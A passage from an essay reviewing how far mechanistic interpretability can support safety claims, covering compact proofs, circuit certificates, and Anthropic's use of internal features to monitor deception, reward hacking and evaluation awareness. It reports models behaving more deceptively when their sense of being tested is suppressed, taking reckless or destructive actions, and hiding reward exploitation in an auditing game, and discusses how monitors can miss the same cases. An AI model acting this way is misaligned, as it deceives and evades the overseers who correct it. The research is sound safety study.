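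*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies another well-studied toy task, adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Earlier researchers described the MLP by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but compresses nothing and becomes impossible for larger inputs. This paper explains the MLP as approximating an integral by a sum, and uses this to bound the error.

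The main obstacle to larger models is that worst-case errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't accumulate. One suggestion is to replace worst-case bounds with arguments about what typically happens, which would weaken the guarantee.

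A proof also needs an exact definition of the property to be proved, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "does not deceive the user". And like any average, average accuracy can be high even when a model fails in rare, hazardous cases. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

Hadad and colleagues prove something closer to faithfulness. They give a circuit and the full network the same input and use verification software to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a region around a given image. A second version fixes the circuit's input and lets the rest of the network take any values it could reach on inputs in the region. This is a worst-case form of ablation with borrowed activations. Circuits that had passed ordinary tests on sampled inputs failed after tiny changes.

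These certificates cover infinitely many inputs, but only close to the chosen images, and the networks are vision models small enough for current verification software. Finding a circuit in which every part is needed can also require a number of checks that grows quadratically with the number of parts. A certificate strengthens the claim that the circuit reproduces behaviour near the tested inputs, but it doesn't show that those inputs represent the inputs the model will receive in deployment.

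### Internal evidence in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks, show how a developer uses evidence from a model's internals when deciding whether to release it. The late 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers features that Anthropic monitored for deception by omission, and experiments that inhibited the model's representations of being evaluated. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

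Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on it, reports that Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features mattered causally. The feature labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

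The card for Claude Opus 4.7, published the same month, treats such monitoring as an established procedure. Anthropic selected features for deception, reward hacking, distress and awareness of evaluation by comparing contrasting pairs of texts. It then sampled transcripts from training and had people review those where a feature's activation exceeded the 99th percentile. The studies of reasoning features also selected features by contrast, so these labels need the same checks. Researchers could test them by inserting suspicious words into harmless transcripts and rewording deceptive ones. The threshold also matters, because nobody reviews transcripts in which the feature is only weakly active.

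Anthropic also suppressed Opus 4.7's representation of being tested, and the model then behaved deceptively more often. The increase was larger than in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model anyway. This experiment helps assess the premise that tests represent deployment, because it estimates how the model behaves when it doesn't represent the situation as a test. The estimate depends on a removal claim. If the model also represents the test in a way that the researchers did not suppress, it could still behave better than it would in real use. If the suppression disrupts something else, the extra deception may partly result from that disruption, so it is useful to compare the effect of suppressing unrelated features by the same amount.

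The summary of the Claude Mythos 5 card relies on internal evidence. Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these actions are transgressive. The second statement is a presence claim about particular episodes. Its weakest part is the feature's label, because a feature that responds to descriptions of rule-breaking would be active in the same episodes.

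Internal evidence is stronger when it suggests a cause that researchers can check by other means. Šekrst and Geld describe several such cases from Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language, and descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another case, the descriptions indicated that the model was ignoring a tool's output and repeating an answer it had computed earlier, and attribution graphs confirmed this.

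The method also helped in an auditing game, where researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor that could read the descriptions found the cause without access to the training data. The researchers could confirm the answer only because they had planted the flaw.

Anthropic's broader conclusions about risk also rest on other evidence. Its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 lists internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as the current safeguards. The evidence in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and the model's ability to reason opaquely and keep secrets. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather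 than "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain, a reason its August 2026 Risk Report discusses. The models' behaviour therefore changed the estimate.

### How much weight interpretability can carry

Some researchers hope that validated explanations will eventually support guarantees. Wu, Jaburi and co-authors hold that any rigorous knowledge of a model's mechanism should yield a guarantee about its performance. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Such knowledge would support absence claims, which behavioural tests on a sample of inputs can't support alone. Sharkey and colleagues add that the field is still far from most of its goals.

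This hope depends on an assumption about networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, but it only conjectures the condition for the programme's success, which it calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If parts of a network have no explanation that people can understand, better tests will reveal this but won't make those parts understandable.

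A more modest position is that interpretability is one layer of evidence among several, which is how Anthropic's reports use it. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* argues that behavioural tests can't give regulators the guarantees they want and sets out eight requirements for audits of a model's internals. These include estimating how much of the model the explanations cover and verifying that corrections last and have no harmful side effects. Current methods fail two of the requirements. They can't find the relevant circuits automatically in large models, or translate them faithfully into the concepts of experts in medicine or law with a figure for coverage. Without that figure, nobody can judge how much of the model is left out of a claim that something is absent.

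Layers of monitoring add the most when they fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 10% of deceptive cases independently, together they miss 1%. But if an alarm on internal features and a second model that reads the transcripts both respond mainly to wording, they may miss the same cases, and their combined miss rate would be close to that of one alone.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability is misguided. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any such compression would lose the edge cases, where many of the risks arise. They also point out that Google DeepMind gave mechanistic interpretability a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results with SAEs, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.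 For a claim that a monitor works, that comparison matters more than any faithfulness score, because a monitor doesn't need to explain the model's computation to detect harmful requests.

The compression argument is strongest against absence claims. The compact proofs show the problem on a tiny scale, where guaranteed accuracy fell from 99.92% to 70.2% as the proofs became shorter. The argument is weaker against presence claims, which need an explanation of only one behaviour, not the whole model. An explanation used in a proof also doesn't have to fit in anyone's memory, because a computer can check it.

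Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study representations spread over many neurons, and to use them to monitor and control a model without tracing its mechanisms. This doesn't require a complete decomposition. But a direction for honesty, like a feature, can respond to honest-sounding words, and a model may still have a second representation of a dangerous goal after the first is suppressed. A safety case built on such directions would need the same tests with reworded inputs, and the same search for other routes to the behavior after a direction is removed.
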